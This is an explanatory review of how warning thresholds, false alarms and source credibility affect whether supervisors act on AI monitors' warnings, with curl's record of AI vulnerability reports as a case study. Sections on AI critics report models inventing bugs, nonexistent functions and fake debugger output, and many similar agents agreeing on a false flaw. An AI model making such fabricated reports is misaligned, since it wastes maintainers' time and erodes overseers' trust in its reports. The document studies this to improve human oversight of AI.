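Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, tested warnings on people who were already watching for danger. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam clips, each containing a hazard, and pressed a key to show which side the hazard was on. In the half of the experiment with warnings, a beep sounded in 80% of clips, between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after. Missing and badly timed warnings did little harm. Drivers responded faster with a beep than without one at every timing and remained more than 90% accurate.

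The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, added clips without hazards, some of which had false beeps. The presence or absence of a beep matched the clip 80% of the time for one group and 50% of the time for the other. Beeps didn't help either group detect real hazards faster or more accurately. Ignoring the 50% beep was sensible, because it carried no information. The drivers also had little need for the 80% beep, since they located about 93% of hazards correctly anyway. False alarms may not fully explain the result, because the share of clips with hazards also fell from 100% to 50% between the experiments.

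Song and Wolfe cite driving-simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same across different false-alarm rates. Drivers in those studies heard at most eight false alarms in a session, whereas drivers in the new experiment heard at least 20. People may tolerate a certain number of false alarms before they stop responding. They may also forgive an alarm with an understandable cause, such as a pedestrian who walks towards the road and then stops. Equal response rates at different levels of reliability can mean either that people are still answering the warnings or that they have all stopped.

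People can also give a bad warning too much weight. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly learned to allow for a warning's accuracy but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. Participants in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* underused an alarm that was more accurate than they were and followed one that was less accurate. Feedback after each decision improved their use of the better alarm but didn't stop them from following the worse one.

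### How false alarms affect trust in silence

If false alarms reduced only compliance and misses reduced only reliance, a designer could estimate the two effects separately. Most of Manzey and colleagues' results fit this account. In their first experiment, students let containers with a green light pass as long as at least 86% of green lights were correct, regardless of how many false alarms the system produced.

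Students became more sensitive to misses when they could check. When the share of green lights that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, they went from checking almost none of them to checking about 40%. This sensitivity may matter less for rare problems, because unflagged cases are nearly always harmless. In the worked example, 99.95% of unflagged cases are harmless with detector A and 99.85% with detector B.

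Other studies that Manzey and colleagues cite found that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, and Ugarov and colleagues' experiment contains an example. Its 207 participants stood to lose $20 if a black ball came up, and could pay $5 to insure against the loss. They knew the probability of a black ball and received a hint from a cartoon gremlin chosen at random from a group. Honest gremlins named the true colour, but some groups also contained gremlins that always said "black" or always said "white".

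When the only dishonest gremlins were the ones that always answered "black", a hint of "white" could only come from an honest gremlin, so the ball was certainly white. Yet 28% of participants paid for protection, compared with 5% when all the gremlins were honest. False alarms had made people doubt a "white" hint even when it couldn't be wrong. A supervisor who has seen many false flags from an AI monitor might likewise start rechecking cases it passed.

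Ugarov and colleagues also asked what participants would pay for hints from different groups. For a risk-neutral person who would not otherwise pay for protection, each extra percentage point of false alarms reduces a hint's value in proportion to (1 − *b*)*c*, where *b* is the base rate, and each extra point of misses reduces it in proportion to *b*(*L* − *c*). When 10% of balls were black, a point of false alarms should have lowered the price by 4.5 cents and a point of misses by 1.5 cents. When half were black, a point of misses should have lowered the price more than a point of false alarms.

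Participants lowered their offers by about the same amount for either type of error, whatever the base rate. When black balls were rare, they overpaid by an average of about 60 cents for hints prone to false alarms. Many seem to have treated both errors as one quantity, the share of dishonest gremlins, and about a third cited the gremlins' dishonesty as a reason for their choices.

An organisation that compares AI monitors by overall accuracy makes a similar mistake. In the worked example, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds about 100 hours per 10,000 cases, while raising the miss rate by one point adds about 50. The false alarms add more hours, even though a single miss uses 100 times as many hours as a check, because harmless cases are far more common.

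These calculations don't always favour a high threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. It concludes that systems prone to misses do enough harm to justify some extra false alarms. The best threshold depends largely on whether people can check an alarm easily and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

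### Warnings that state a likelihood

Instead of relying on a single threshold, a designer can use a likelihood alarm, which has several warning levels, each with its own PPV. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared four alarms in the same simulated chemical plant. All four used equally sensitive detectors, 30% of the containers were faulty, and students had no way to check whether a warning was correct. The analysis covered 59 students.

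| Alarm | PPV at each warning level | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| One level, low threshold | 43% | Answered some alarms |
| One level, high threshold | 69% | Answered nearly all alarms |
| Two levels | 29% and 88% | Answered some of the lower, nearly all of the higher |
| Three levels | 18%, 50% and 88% | Mostly ignored the lowest; half the students answered nearly all of the middle level |

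Students with the single high-threshold alarm let the fewest faulty containers through. Their alarm missed more faulty containers than the other alarms did, but they made up for this by responding almost every time it went off. The result supports the reasoning behind detector B, though the experiment used a far higher base rate and equal penalties for both errors.

The three-level alarm came second. Its users distinguished good containers from faulty ones better than users of the low-threshold alarm did, while the two-level alarm's advantage wasn't statistically significant. Many students seem to have treated the lowest of the three levels as silence and the middle one as a full alarm, which is close to having one high threshold.

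A lower warning level may add little. If A and B in the worked example were one detector, its designer could mark B's 85 flags as "likely" and A's additional 458 as "possible". Supervisors who acted on a share of each level's flags equal to its PPV would handle about 14 problems from the "likely" flags and fewer than one from the "possible" flags. The lower level is useful mainly if somebody has the time, or an instruction, to check its flags.

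Zirk and colleagues recommend a high threshold where problems develop gradually, as many do in medicine, because a stricter alarm may then sound later rather than miss the problem. They doubt that developers will accept the extra misses elsewhere, since they could be held responsible, and consider the three-level alarm a good compromise. Song and Wolfe cite a driving-simulator study in which graded alerts led to fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings than single-level alerts did, and drivers trusted them more.

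### AI critics that invent problems

An AI system that reviews code or documents also has a warning threshold, even if nobody has set it as a number, because its training and instructions affect how readily it objects. Its false alarms can be detailed accounts of problems that don't exist. *ConceptRM* (2026) lists invented faults, references to things that aren't there and mistaken fixes among the common errors in AI code review. Inexperienced developers may accept these errors, and experienced ones have to spend time disproving them.

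*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's paper on CriticGPT, was an early attempt to measure this problem. Contractors inserted bugs into code and rated critiques of it from 1 to 7 on whether they caught the inserted bug, whether they covered all the serious problems, and whether they contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. Long critiques that make many points tend to score higher on the first two measures, so an evaluation that left out invented bugs would favour a critic that objects to everything.

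Even a small change in the instructions can make an AI warn more readily, as lowering the threshold would. In one comparison from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged whether short programs met their specifications. When asked only for a verdict, it accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones. When also asked for an explanation, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected 451 correct ones.

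Asking the model for explanations avoided 19 misses but added 267 false alarms, about 14 for each miss avoided. That is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program is more than 14 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. The model's mistaken objections included requirements that weren't in the specification and speculation about how a program would run. A team that adds explanations to make warnings more useful should remeasure the false-alarm rate.

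OpenAI chose a higher threshold for its automated code reviewer, which *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the company favoured precision, another name for PPV, over the share of bugs caught, to keep developers' trust. The system reviews more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz reported in a 2025 talk on the system that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive.

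These are some of the few figures on how people respond to an AI critic in daily use, and they suggest that developers haven't learned to ignore it. But 52.7% is a response rate and can't be read as a PPV, because a developer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or leave a real bug in place. The figures also don't show how many bugs went unflagged because of the higher threshold.

For some tasks, the detector is too weak for any threshold to help. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviewers on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. OpenCode found 3.9% of the flaws that human reviewers had raised and Claude found 3.2%. Codex did worst, often writing only a single dismissive sentence. In one case, OpenCode praised a file's folder structure, although the human reviewer had objected that one of the folders didn't exist.

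In another of the paper's examples of invention, Codex and Claude claimed that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support. This example is doubtful, because Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025. The models may have checked an older file against newer facts. A supervisor could easily mistake this kind of false alarm for an invention.

Developers can also keep a low threshold and add a second check before a warning reaches anyone. *HalluJudge* (2026), tested on Atlassian's software projects, checks whether an AI reviewer's comment fits the code it refers to, at an average cost of less than a cent. It scored 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of cases found. Its assessments agreed with developers' preferences about 67% of the time, so developers don't always want a comment that fits the code.

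A second check can be very effective when its errors are independent of the first detector's. Suppose the check keeps 85% of detector A's true flags and removes 85% of its false ones. About 113 flags remain, of which 38 are true, and the PPV rises from 8% to 34%. Together, detector A and the check catch about three more problems than detector B but raise about 25 more false flags.

However, AI critics often share errors. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. Because the models were similar, the other agents' agreement added almost no evidence beyond the first agent's judgment.

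The same paper describes the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data and paid rewards for reports of security flaws. AI-generated reports pushed the share that the project could confirm below 5%, and it permanently closed the reward programme, even to people whose reports were true. If the project had required a working demonstration of the flaw with each report, many of the invented reports would have failed before a maintainer had to read them.

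## Giving supervisors grounds to believe the AI

When the curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws in February 2026, its maintainers had good reason to doubt any report written with AI help. By October, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, was describing such reports in *ignore the slop* (2026) as usually accurate but far too wordy. By then the project had received hundreds of them within a few months, which is much more experience than most supervisors have when they must judge an AI.

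A source's credibility includes competence (the ability to tell whether something is wrong), goodwill (concern for the people the warning affects), and absence of self-interest (the sender gains nothing if the supervisor acts). A surgeon who recommends an operation may be skilled and kind and still earn a fee from it. Sartore and Signori's *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance* describes the standard theory of source credibility, which has only two parts, expertise and trustworthiness. It also cites 2025 research in which health information from a language model could be rated higher than human-written information for accuracy but lower for trust.

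### What managers look for in an employee

Managers seem to respond to both competence and goodwill when an employee speaks up. Duan, Zhou and Yu (2021, *A dual-process model of voice endorsement*) distinguished cognition-based trust, which rests on evidence that a person is able and reliable, from affect-based trust, which rests on an emotional bond. In their three-wave survey, managers gave more endorsement to employees who performed their tasks well and to those with a proactive personality. Both kinds of trust helped to explain these links. As in the Zhejiang survey, good performers may simply have had better suggestions.

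An AI monitor can earn cognition-based trust through its results. A friendly manner might produce something like affect-based trust, but it isn't evidence that a warning is true.

Motive also matters, though supervisors don't seem to demand pure altruism. In *Prosocial, Pro-Self, or Combined?*, Duan, Zong and colleagues (2026) compared concerns that serve other people, the speaker, or both. They interviewed 23 people, ran two experiments with 213 and 214 participants, and followed 304 people in a field study. Supervisors saw more warmth and competence in employees whose concerns served others or both than in those who spoke only for themselves, and saw the most authenticity in those whose concerns served both. Each of these three impressions increased supervisors' endorsement of the concerns.

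The surprising result concerns authenticity. An employee who asks for a safer machine to protect the whole team, "and my own back", may seem more frank than one who mentions only the team. If the same holds for AI, a vendor that is open about its commercial interest in a monitor might lose less credibility than one that claims to care only about safety. That is a guess, since these studies concerned employees.

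### Why managers act on secondhand reports

*Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) examined more than two million reports that employees made through internal reporting systems at publicly traded US companies. Managers were more likely to find secondhand reports credible, and to act on them, than reports from people describing their own experience, which is the opposite of what many people would expect.

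The size of the difference is uncertain. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (Stubben and Welch, 2019) examined reports to more than 1,000 firms from 2004 to 2017 and found that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2025) covers the same years and a similar number of reports but says secondhand reports were nearly twice as likely to succeed.

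Stubben and colleagues then ran experiments to find out why. Managers suspected that people reporting their own experiences were acting in their own interest. They assumed that people pass on a colleague's concern only when it is legitimate. According to the *Harvard Business Review* article, they thought these people wanted to help and had already vetted the information. Yet managers say they find firsthand accounts more credible, so an auditor who asks supervisors which warnings they trust may get an answer that their decisions contradict.

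Secondhand reports may also be better. Stubben and Welch note that people file petty complaints on their own behalf, such as one about a stapler that a colleague moved, but rarely file them for somebody else. People who saw serious wrongdoing may stay silent because they took part in it, so a colleague's report may be the only one. Firms with more secondhand reports also tended to have fewer lawsuits and government fines. If secondhand reports are better, managers' suspicion of firsthand ones is reasonable. The hotline data can't settle this, because managers themselves decide which reports count as "substantiated" and may investigate harder when they expect a report to be true.

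Only a little filtering is needed to produce a difference of this size. Suppose 30% of the concerns that employees have are well founded (the numbers are invented). Colleagues who hear about them pass on 80% of the well-founded concerns and 40% of the others. The share of passed-on concerns that are well founded is then

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%,

about half as high again as the original 30%. If colleagues passed on the same share of both kinds, the figure would stay at 30%, however trustworthy the colleagues seemed.

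An AI monitor that reports another agent's misconduct is passing on something that happened to somebody else. Supervisors may trust it as they would a colleague because they assume it has discarded the weak cases. Some systems filter cases this way, but an assistant that forwards every complaint does not. The designer can spare supervisors from having to assume by showing them how many cases the system examined, how many it set aside, and how often later checks found that it had set aside a real problem.

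### Does an AI gain from seeming disinterested?

If suspicion of motives makes firsthand reports less credible, an AI should have an advantage because it has no career to advance. The evidence for this advantage is indirect.

Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes an experiment with 291 people in the United States. They saw six news headlines shown as social media posts, with a verdict from an AI fact-checker or human ones. Some verdicts cited contradictory evidence, some pointed to suspicious wording, and some gave no reason. Participants trusted the two kinds of fact-checker about equally. They assumed the AI was objective and accurate, which raised their trust in it, but they also thought it lacked human judgement, which lowered that trust by about as much.

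Participants tended to trust AI more than people to scan large numbers of posts for telltale signs, but to trust people more to piece together evidence from several sources. Supervisors with similar beliefs would more readily accept an AI's claim that a log contains an odd command than its claim that the command was part of a cover-up.

Appearing neutral may help an AI most where people distrust the human alternative. Horne (2025), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, randomly assigned 2,049 people to see warning labels from the social media platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI, or to a control condition. Every kind of label reduced trust in false information, and the AI's labels reduced it modestly more than the rest. The AI's labels also reduced people's willingness to share false information the most, while labels from other users made no significant difference to sharing.

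AI labels worked significantly better than all the others among people with little trust in news organisations, but had no advantage among people with high trust in them. The distrustful group may have seen fact-checkers as partisan and the AI as neutral, but they may equally have thought the AI was more competent. A hospital where nurses suspect that managers use safety reports to assign blame might see a similar pattern. Horne's main results concern labels on false information, so they are evidence of how strongly people respond to a warning, not of whether people would reject a mistaken one.

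People may also judge an AI's warning by the motives of the company behind it. Anthropic had promoted its Mythos model as dangerously good at finding security flaws, and in May 2026 Stenberg dismissed the publicity as mostly marketing. He and his colleagues still spent hours investigating the flaws Mythos reported in curl. A supervisor with less time might have used the vendor's motives as a reason not to investigate.

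Removing a real conflict of interest is more useful than adopting a neutral tone. Supervisors have good reason to be suspicious of a monitor if its vendor is paid for each flag, or if it reports on the vendor's competitors but not on the vendor's own products.

### The same message from an AI and from a person

Several experiments have compared AI with human sources more directly, with mixed results. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China, in which people trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Trust and the intention to take protective action rose further when both sources gave the same warning.

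When the two sources conflicted, people tended to follow whichever gave the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. This rule is sensible when precautions are easy to take and the disaster could be deadly, but it gives the most influence to the source that warns most readily, even if people trust that source less. Supervisors could therefore follow a monitor with a low warning threshold over a more careful human judgement, at least until they became familiar with its false alarms.

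*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that attributing a message to an expert made little difference to how much it persuaded readers. In mid-2024, 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

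The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, but the difference was not significant. The labels also didn't significantly affect judgements of accuracy or willingness to share. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in support runs from 2.89 points less for the AI label to 0.80 points more, so a modest penalty is still possible. A gap of 2.89 points would be nearly a third of the messages' average effect. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

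Sartore and Signori found that women trusted an AI less than a human professional but were about as willing to follow its advice. They showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a recommendation to book either a mammogram or psychotherapy. The same wording came from either a human professional or a realistic avatar of that professional, clearly labelled as AI. On seven-point scales, the women rated the AI as less trustworthy (5.08 against 5.73) and its advice as slightly less accurate (5.25 against 5.64). Their intention to follow the advice was almost identical, at 4.82 for the AI and 4.72 for the human. It differed far more by service, averaging 5.50 for mammograms and 4.11 for psychotherapy.

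Sartore and Signori attribute this to the closer reading that high stakes encourage. But they didn't measure how much the women felt was at stake, and they had no low-stakes message for comparison. The effect of the source on intention also differed significantly between the two services, so the similar averages may combine a gain for one with a loss for the other. Sartore and Signori write that the AI seemed eerier, but the averages they print show the opposite. They also cite a 2026 study of cancer screening in which AI avatars did lower people's intentions, and they suspect that clear disclosure explains the difference.

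Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, measured behaviour with real money. Each of 977 Americans watched 20 ten-cent coins disappear, one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins. The rule was to wait until a minus sign became a plus, which took 12 seconds, so following it cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Half the participants learned that the rule had been chosen by ChatGPT, and the other half that it had been chosen by another user of the same research website.

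The rule's origin made no practical difference. Of the participants given ChatGPT's rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% of those given the human's. An equivalence test ruled out a gap of more than 6.7 percentage points. Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but those who felt closer to the rule's author weren't significantly more likely to follow it in the main task. Closeness mattered only when participants said what they would do if a certain percentage of other people obeyed the rule or disapproved of breaking it.

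This is good evidence that people don't refuse an instruction merely because it comes from an AI. It is less reassuring about their judgement, since nearly two-thirds of participants gave up money to follow a pointless rule. The experiment also didn't require anyone to believe a claim, whereas a supervisor deciding whether a patient has sepsis has to judge whether the AI is right and has the authority to overrule it.

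### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared AI with different human sources. The Chinese participants compared it with a government responsible for disaster warnings, while Suri and colleagues' participants compared it with an anonymous stranger. An AI that does as well as a stranger might still do much worse than a head nurse whom the staff have known for ten years.

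People's beliefs about who is good at the task also matter. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave participants identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, and described both sources as 80% accurate. Participants answered each question, saw the advice and could then change their answer.

| Task | Expected to do better | Answers changed after "AI" advice | Answers changed after "human" advice |
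|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a painting's period | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Identify a city from a photo | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Guess income from census data | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Detect sarcasm | People | 34.0% | 39.8% |

The label affected whether people used the advice, but those who used it changed their answers by similar amounts under either label. Since the advice was the same, any difference in its use meant that some people were making a mistake. In the painting task, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label and by 7.1 with the human label, so people who thought the advice came from humans benefited less from it.

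Professional knowledge may reduce the effect of the label. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy various skin lesions, and gave them advice from a real AI model. The dermatologists changed 29.7% of their answers when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and 29.8% when it was labeled as coming from a human. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to use advice from either source. The group was small, and the supposed human adviser was a stranger, whereas doctors usually consult colleagues they know.

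Results also depend on what researchers measure. Asking people whether they trust an AI tends to reveal doubts, as it did among Sartore and Signori's participants, but asking what they will do may not. Only Suri et al. and Vodrahalli et al. recorded decisions, which had little in common with disciplining an employee or shutting down an AI agent.

None of these experiments gave working supervisors the same concern once from an AI and once from a subordinate. *Do managers trust AI?* comes closer, with a scenario experiment in which 192 US managers considered a suggestion from either a human collaborator or an AI system and preferred the human's. Managers who were less inclined to compare themselves with other people were more willing to take the AI's advice. But a suggestion is easier to turn down than a warning, and the managers weren't dealing with a real problem at work.

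A direct test would give supervisors the same true and false concerns, with the same evidence, vary only whether an AI or a person raised them, and record which ones supervisors acted on. If they acted on fewer of the true concerns when the AI raised them, the organisation would have a credibility problem to fix. Their doubts would be useful if they dismissed more of the AI's false concerns but still acted on as many of its true ones.

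### Learning from a track record: the curl project

Supervisors who work with the same AI for months can judge it from experience instead of general beliefs about machines. Few organisations have documented this as openly as curl, whose software runs on billions of devices. Posts, talks and weekly messages by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, cover the whole of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What the project received | What it did |
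|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 February | Fewer than one useful report in 20 | Ended rewards and left HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws |
| March to May | More than one report a day, of better quality than ever | Returned to HackerOne and investigated the reports |
| 6 May | Five "confirmed" flaws from a scan with Mythos | Accepted one, of low severity |
| Late October | About ten new reports a day | Began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public |
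| 5 November | 45 claimed flaws from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | Accepted five, all of low severity |
| Week to 21 November | Eight new reports | Accepted none |
| Week to 5 December | 25 more findings from OSS-Scanner | Postponed them until after the next release |

Slides from Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include one of the early reports, which described a crash that didn't happen, in a function that didn't exist, with made-up output from a debugging tool. In another talk, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg explained that there had been too many such reports to keep sorting them.

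Even then, the maintainers didn't reject AI as such. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Stenberg, at a conference in early February, described AI tools that had found flaws other tools missed. An account of the Mythos scan on Stenberg's blog, where his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) also appears, credits AI code analysers with between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. The maintainers were using their own AI tools while fending off AI-written reports from strangers. The tools and the reports had separate track records, so a single level of trust in "AI" would have been wrong for both.

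The invented reports had nearly disappeared by spring. According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, a post that Stenberg published in April, about 15% to 16% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Better models probably account for much of the improvement, but curl had also stopped paying rewards, which removed one motive for submitting unchecked claims. Reporters now also often include a working demonstration of the problem. These changes overlapped, so we can't tell from curl's experience how much each one contributed.

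The November batch shows why a track record needs a clear definition of success. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner made 45 reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. The maintainers agreed with five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was entirely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described.

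The scanner's PPV was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for real problems of any kind. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the 11%. A maintainer who sees both figures, rather than one overall accuracy score, can reasonably believe that a report describes a real problem but doubt that the problem is a vulnerability.

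If a source nearly always overstates severity, a supervisor can allow for this by marking down all its ratings. Ratings that erred in both directions would have little value. In October, Stenberg wrote that researchers almost never understate the problems they report to curl, and the scanner's one medium-severity finding also turned out to be low.

A small sample can make a source look better or worse than it is. Five of the scanner's 45 reports identified vulnerabilities, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 5% to 24% for its long-run PPV for vulnerabilities. A source with a PPV of 11% would produce eight reports in a row with no vulnerability about 39% of the time, so the November week without one was no sign that the reports had become worse. Both calculations assume that the reports are independent, but findings from a single AI model may not be.

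Supervisors who judge a source by its average report can also miss the one that matters most. In October, curl fixed one of its worst flaws in a long time. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. According to Stenberg's account, a researcher at Anthropic found it with the same OSS-Scanner that later produced the 45 mostly trivial findings. If the maintainers had already learned to skip that scanner's reports, they might have missed the flaw.

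People can keep trusting or distrusting a source after their evidence for doing so is out of date. In October, Stenberg complained that many curl users still thought the project was overwhelmed by invented reports, months after these had almost stopped. Supervisors who used an early version of an AI monitor may likewise distrust a later version that is better, or trust one that is worse because it makes new mistakes. A published record should therefore give the version of the system, the dates, the number of warnings checked and what counted as a true warning.

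By the end of the year, curl's maintainers had more trouble with trivial findings and their workload than with doubts about whether the findings were real. Stenberg wrote in November that the project might reconsider its part in the scanning programme if the findings stayed so trivial. On 5 December 2026, he reported in his weekly message that the maintainers had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish and a release due in four days. They postponed the scanner's 25 latest findings, all rated low severity, until after the release.

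## Wording the warning and choosing where it appears

Curl's maintainers could adjust for the scanner's inflated severity ratings because they had already read dozens of its reports. A supervisor new to a monitor has little besides the message itself to judge a warning by.

A change in wording can help a supervisor tell true warnings from false ones, or just make the supervisor more willing to accept both. Voice research mostly measures endorsement, so it can't separate the two effects. Experiments with AI advice and cancer-detection software can separate them because the researchers know which advice is right.

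### Direct statements, hints and short alerts

An AI agent with doubts about a task could write "This command will delete the live database" or ask "Have you checked which database this affects?" A direct message from a subordinate may threaten a manager, but it is also easier to understand. *Say it as it is* (2019) tested how directness affects managers' endorsement of suggestions in an experiment and a field study in the United States and a second field study in China. Managers endorsed direct suggestions more often when the employee was credible in the American studies, and when the employee was polite in the Chinese study. According to the abstract of an earlier version, CUHK Business School's *Say what you need to say*, managers were still more likely to endorse a direct and impolite suggestion if they found the employee credible.

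The Chinese study took place in a different company as well as a different country, so national culture may not explain the difference. All three studies concerned suggestions for change, and none involved an AI. They give a monitor with a good record some reason to be direct. The benefit of directness is less certain for a monitor with no record, though a supervisor could easily mistake a hint for one of an agent's routine questions.

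An alert that leaves out what the supervisor already knows is different from one that hints. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested this with spoken AI alerts in *Must AI Spell It Out?*. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing readings from four simulated drones and clicked any reading that became critical. Before each scene, which lasted about 17 seconds, participants received a briefing on either most or few of the problems to come.

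One group's assistant named every problem in full, in order, until it ran out of speaking time. The other group's assistant estimated what the listener knew and shortened some alerts, for example from "drone 3, battery low" to "battery low". It used the time saved to report problems the briefing had left out.

Participants with the second assistant correctly interpreted 95.3% of its short alerts and 97.9% of its full ones. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to work out a short alert once the voice had stopped, but the alert itself was more than a second shorter, so they still understood it sooner. They caught 85.8% of all problems, compared with 78.5% in the group that heard only full alerts. Nearly all of the gain came in scenes with a thin briefing, where the figures were 86.0% and 74.5%.

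Short wording may not have caused that gain. The second assistant also chose different problems and raised them at different times. It mentioned 94% of the problems missing from the briefing, while the first mentioned 38%. As alerts became vaguer, people caught fewer of the problems they covered, from 97% with a full alert to 73% with the vaguest.

Every alert in the experiment was true, so the results show that people can fill in what a short message leaves out, but not that they can tell when to doubt it. A reviewer who opens a flag three hours later has also had no briefing. A warning can safely leave out background that the supervisor has just seen, but it should state the claim and name the system or patient it concerns.

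### Problems, proposals and criticism

Giving a true warning often means telling the supervisor that a plan is wrong. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compares challenging voice, which is speaking up to change accepted policies, with supportive voice, which is speaking up to preserve them. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Topic* summary of the three studies, managers in 281 restaurants gave lower performance ratings to people who used more challenging voice.

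In the second study, 45 business students and professionals played the manager. They saw the challenger as less loyal and more threatening than the supporter, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a bookshop chain's new music department, and challenging voice was again associated with lower endorsement.

Supervisors may resist an AI's objections in the same way. The AI could connect its objection to something the supervisor already wants, for example by writing "This deletion goes beyond the instruction you gave on Monday". If that is true, it also gives the supervisor something to check. But Burris compared requests for change with defences of existing policy, not two ways of phrasing the same request, so there is little reason to expect friendlier phrasing alone to remove the resistance. A warning that sounds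 entirely supportive may also fail to make clear that something is wrong.

Researchers also distinguish prohibitive voice, which raises a concern about possible harm, from promotive voice, which suggests an improvement. In *Who says there's a problem?*, MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues (2020) studied concerns among 55 leaders and 214 of their employees. Leaders read about a hypothetical decision, learned that two messages were waiting, apparently from two of their own employees, and divided 100 points between the messages to show how interested they were in each (Roddel, 2019, *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows*).

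Leaders showed more interest in concerns from high-ranking employees they weren't close to. An AI monitor isn't close to the supervisor either, but it has no rank. An organisation could send the monitor's warnings under a senior manager's name, which might draw some attention to them, including the false ones.

Most of the employees believed they should frame messages to a manager positively, but only about a third of the managers said they preferred this. Half said they considered the employee's strengths and weaknesses instead. Stumpf (2023) interviewed 22 managers in Germany for *Managers' Perceptions of Employee Voice* and found that they didn't distinguish between concerns and suggestions. When they decided whether to endorse an idea, they cared most about whether it was feasible and what it would achieve.

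These managers were describing themselves, and people can be wrong about what persuades them, as the research on secondhand reports showed. Burris's participants did react to the kind of message. Still, neither set of results gives much support to surrounding a concern with good news. Proposing a feasible next step looks more promising, and Stumpf cites earlier research in which managers valued voice more when it came with a solution.

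### How certain the warning should sound

In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) changed a few words in a cancer warning and measured the effect on people's decisions. Across four experiments, 152 students searched breast X-rays for cancer after a short training session. Each student saw 300 images, and the researchers had edited a cancer into 30 of them. A simulated detection aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

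Flagged images carried the message "Cancer Present" in two of the experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. In one experiment of each pair, unflagged images had no message. In the other, they had an all-clear message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Students missed the fewest cancers when flagged images were labelled "Cancer Present" and the rest had no message. The number of healthy images they reported as cancerous didn't differ significantly between the four versions. Their *d′* was also higher with "present" than with "likely", which means they were better at telling cancers from healthy images. The definite wording therefore seems to have improved students' judgement, not just made them say "cancer" more often.

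That result is puzzling because the definite wording was usually wrong. Only 20 of the 110 images that carried it contained a cancer, a PPV of 18%. The students didn't know this figure and received no feedback during the main task. Hospital staff who used the same aid for months would learn how often it was wrong, and might then start to ignore its warnings (a cry-wolf effect).

Part of the advantage may also come from an odd result in one of the other experiments, where students who saw "Cancer Likely" on flagged images and nothing on the rest missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. The definite wording also had a drawback, because it widened the gap between students' miss rates for unflagged and flagged cancers.

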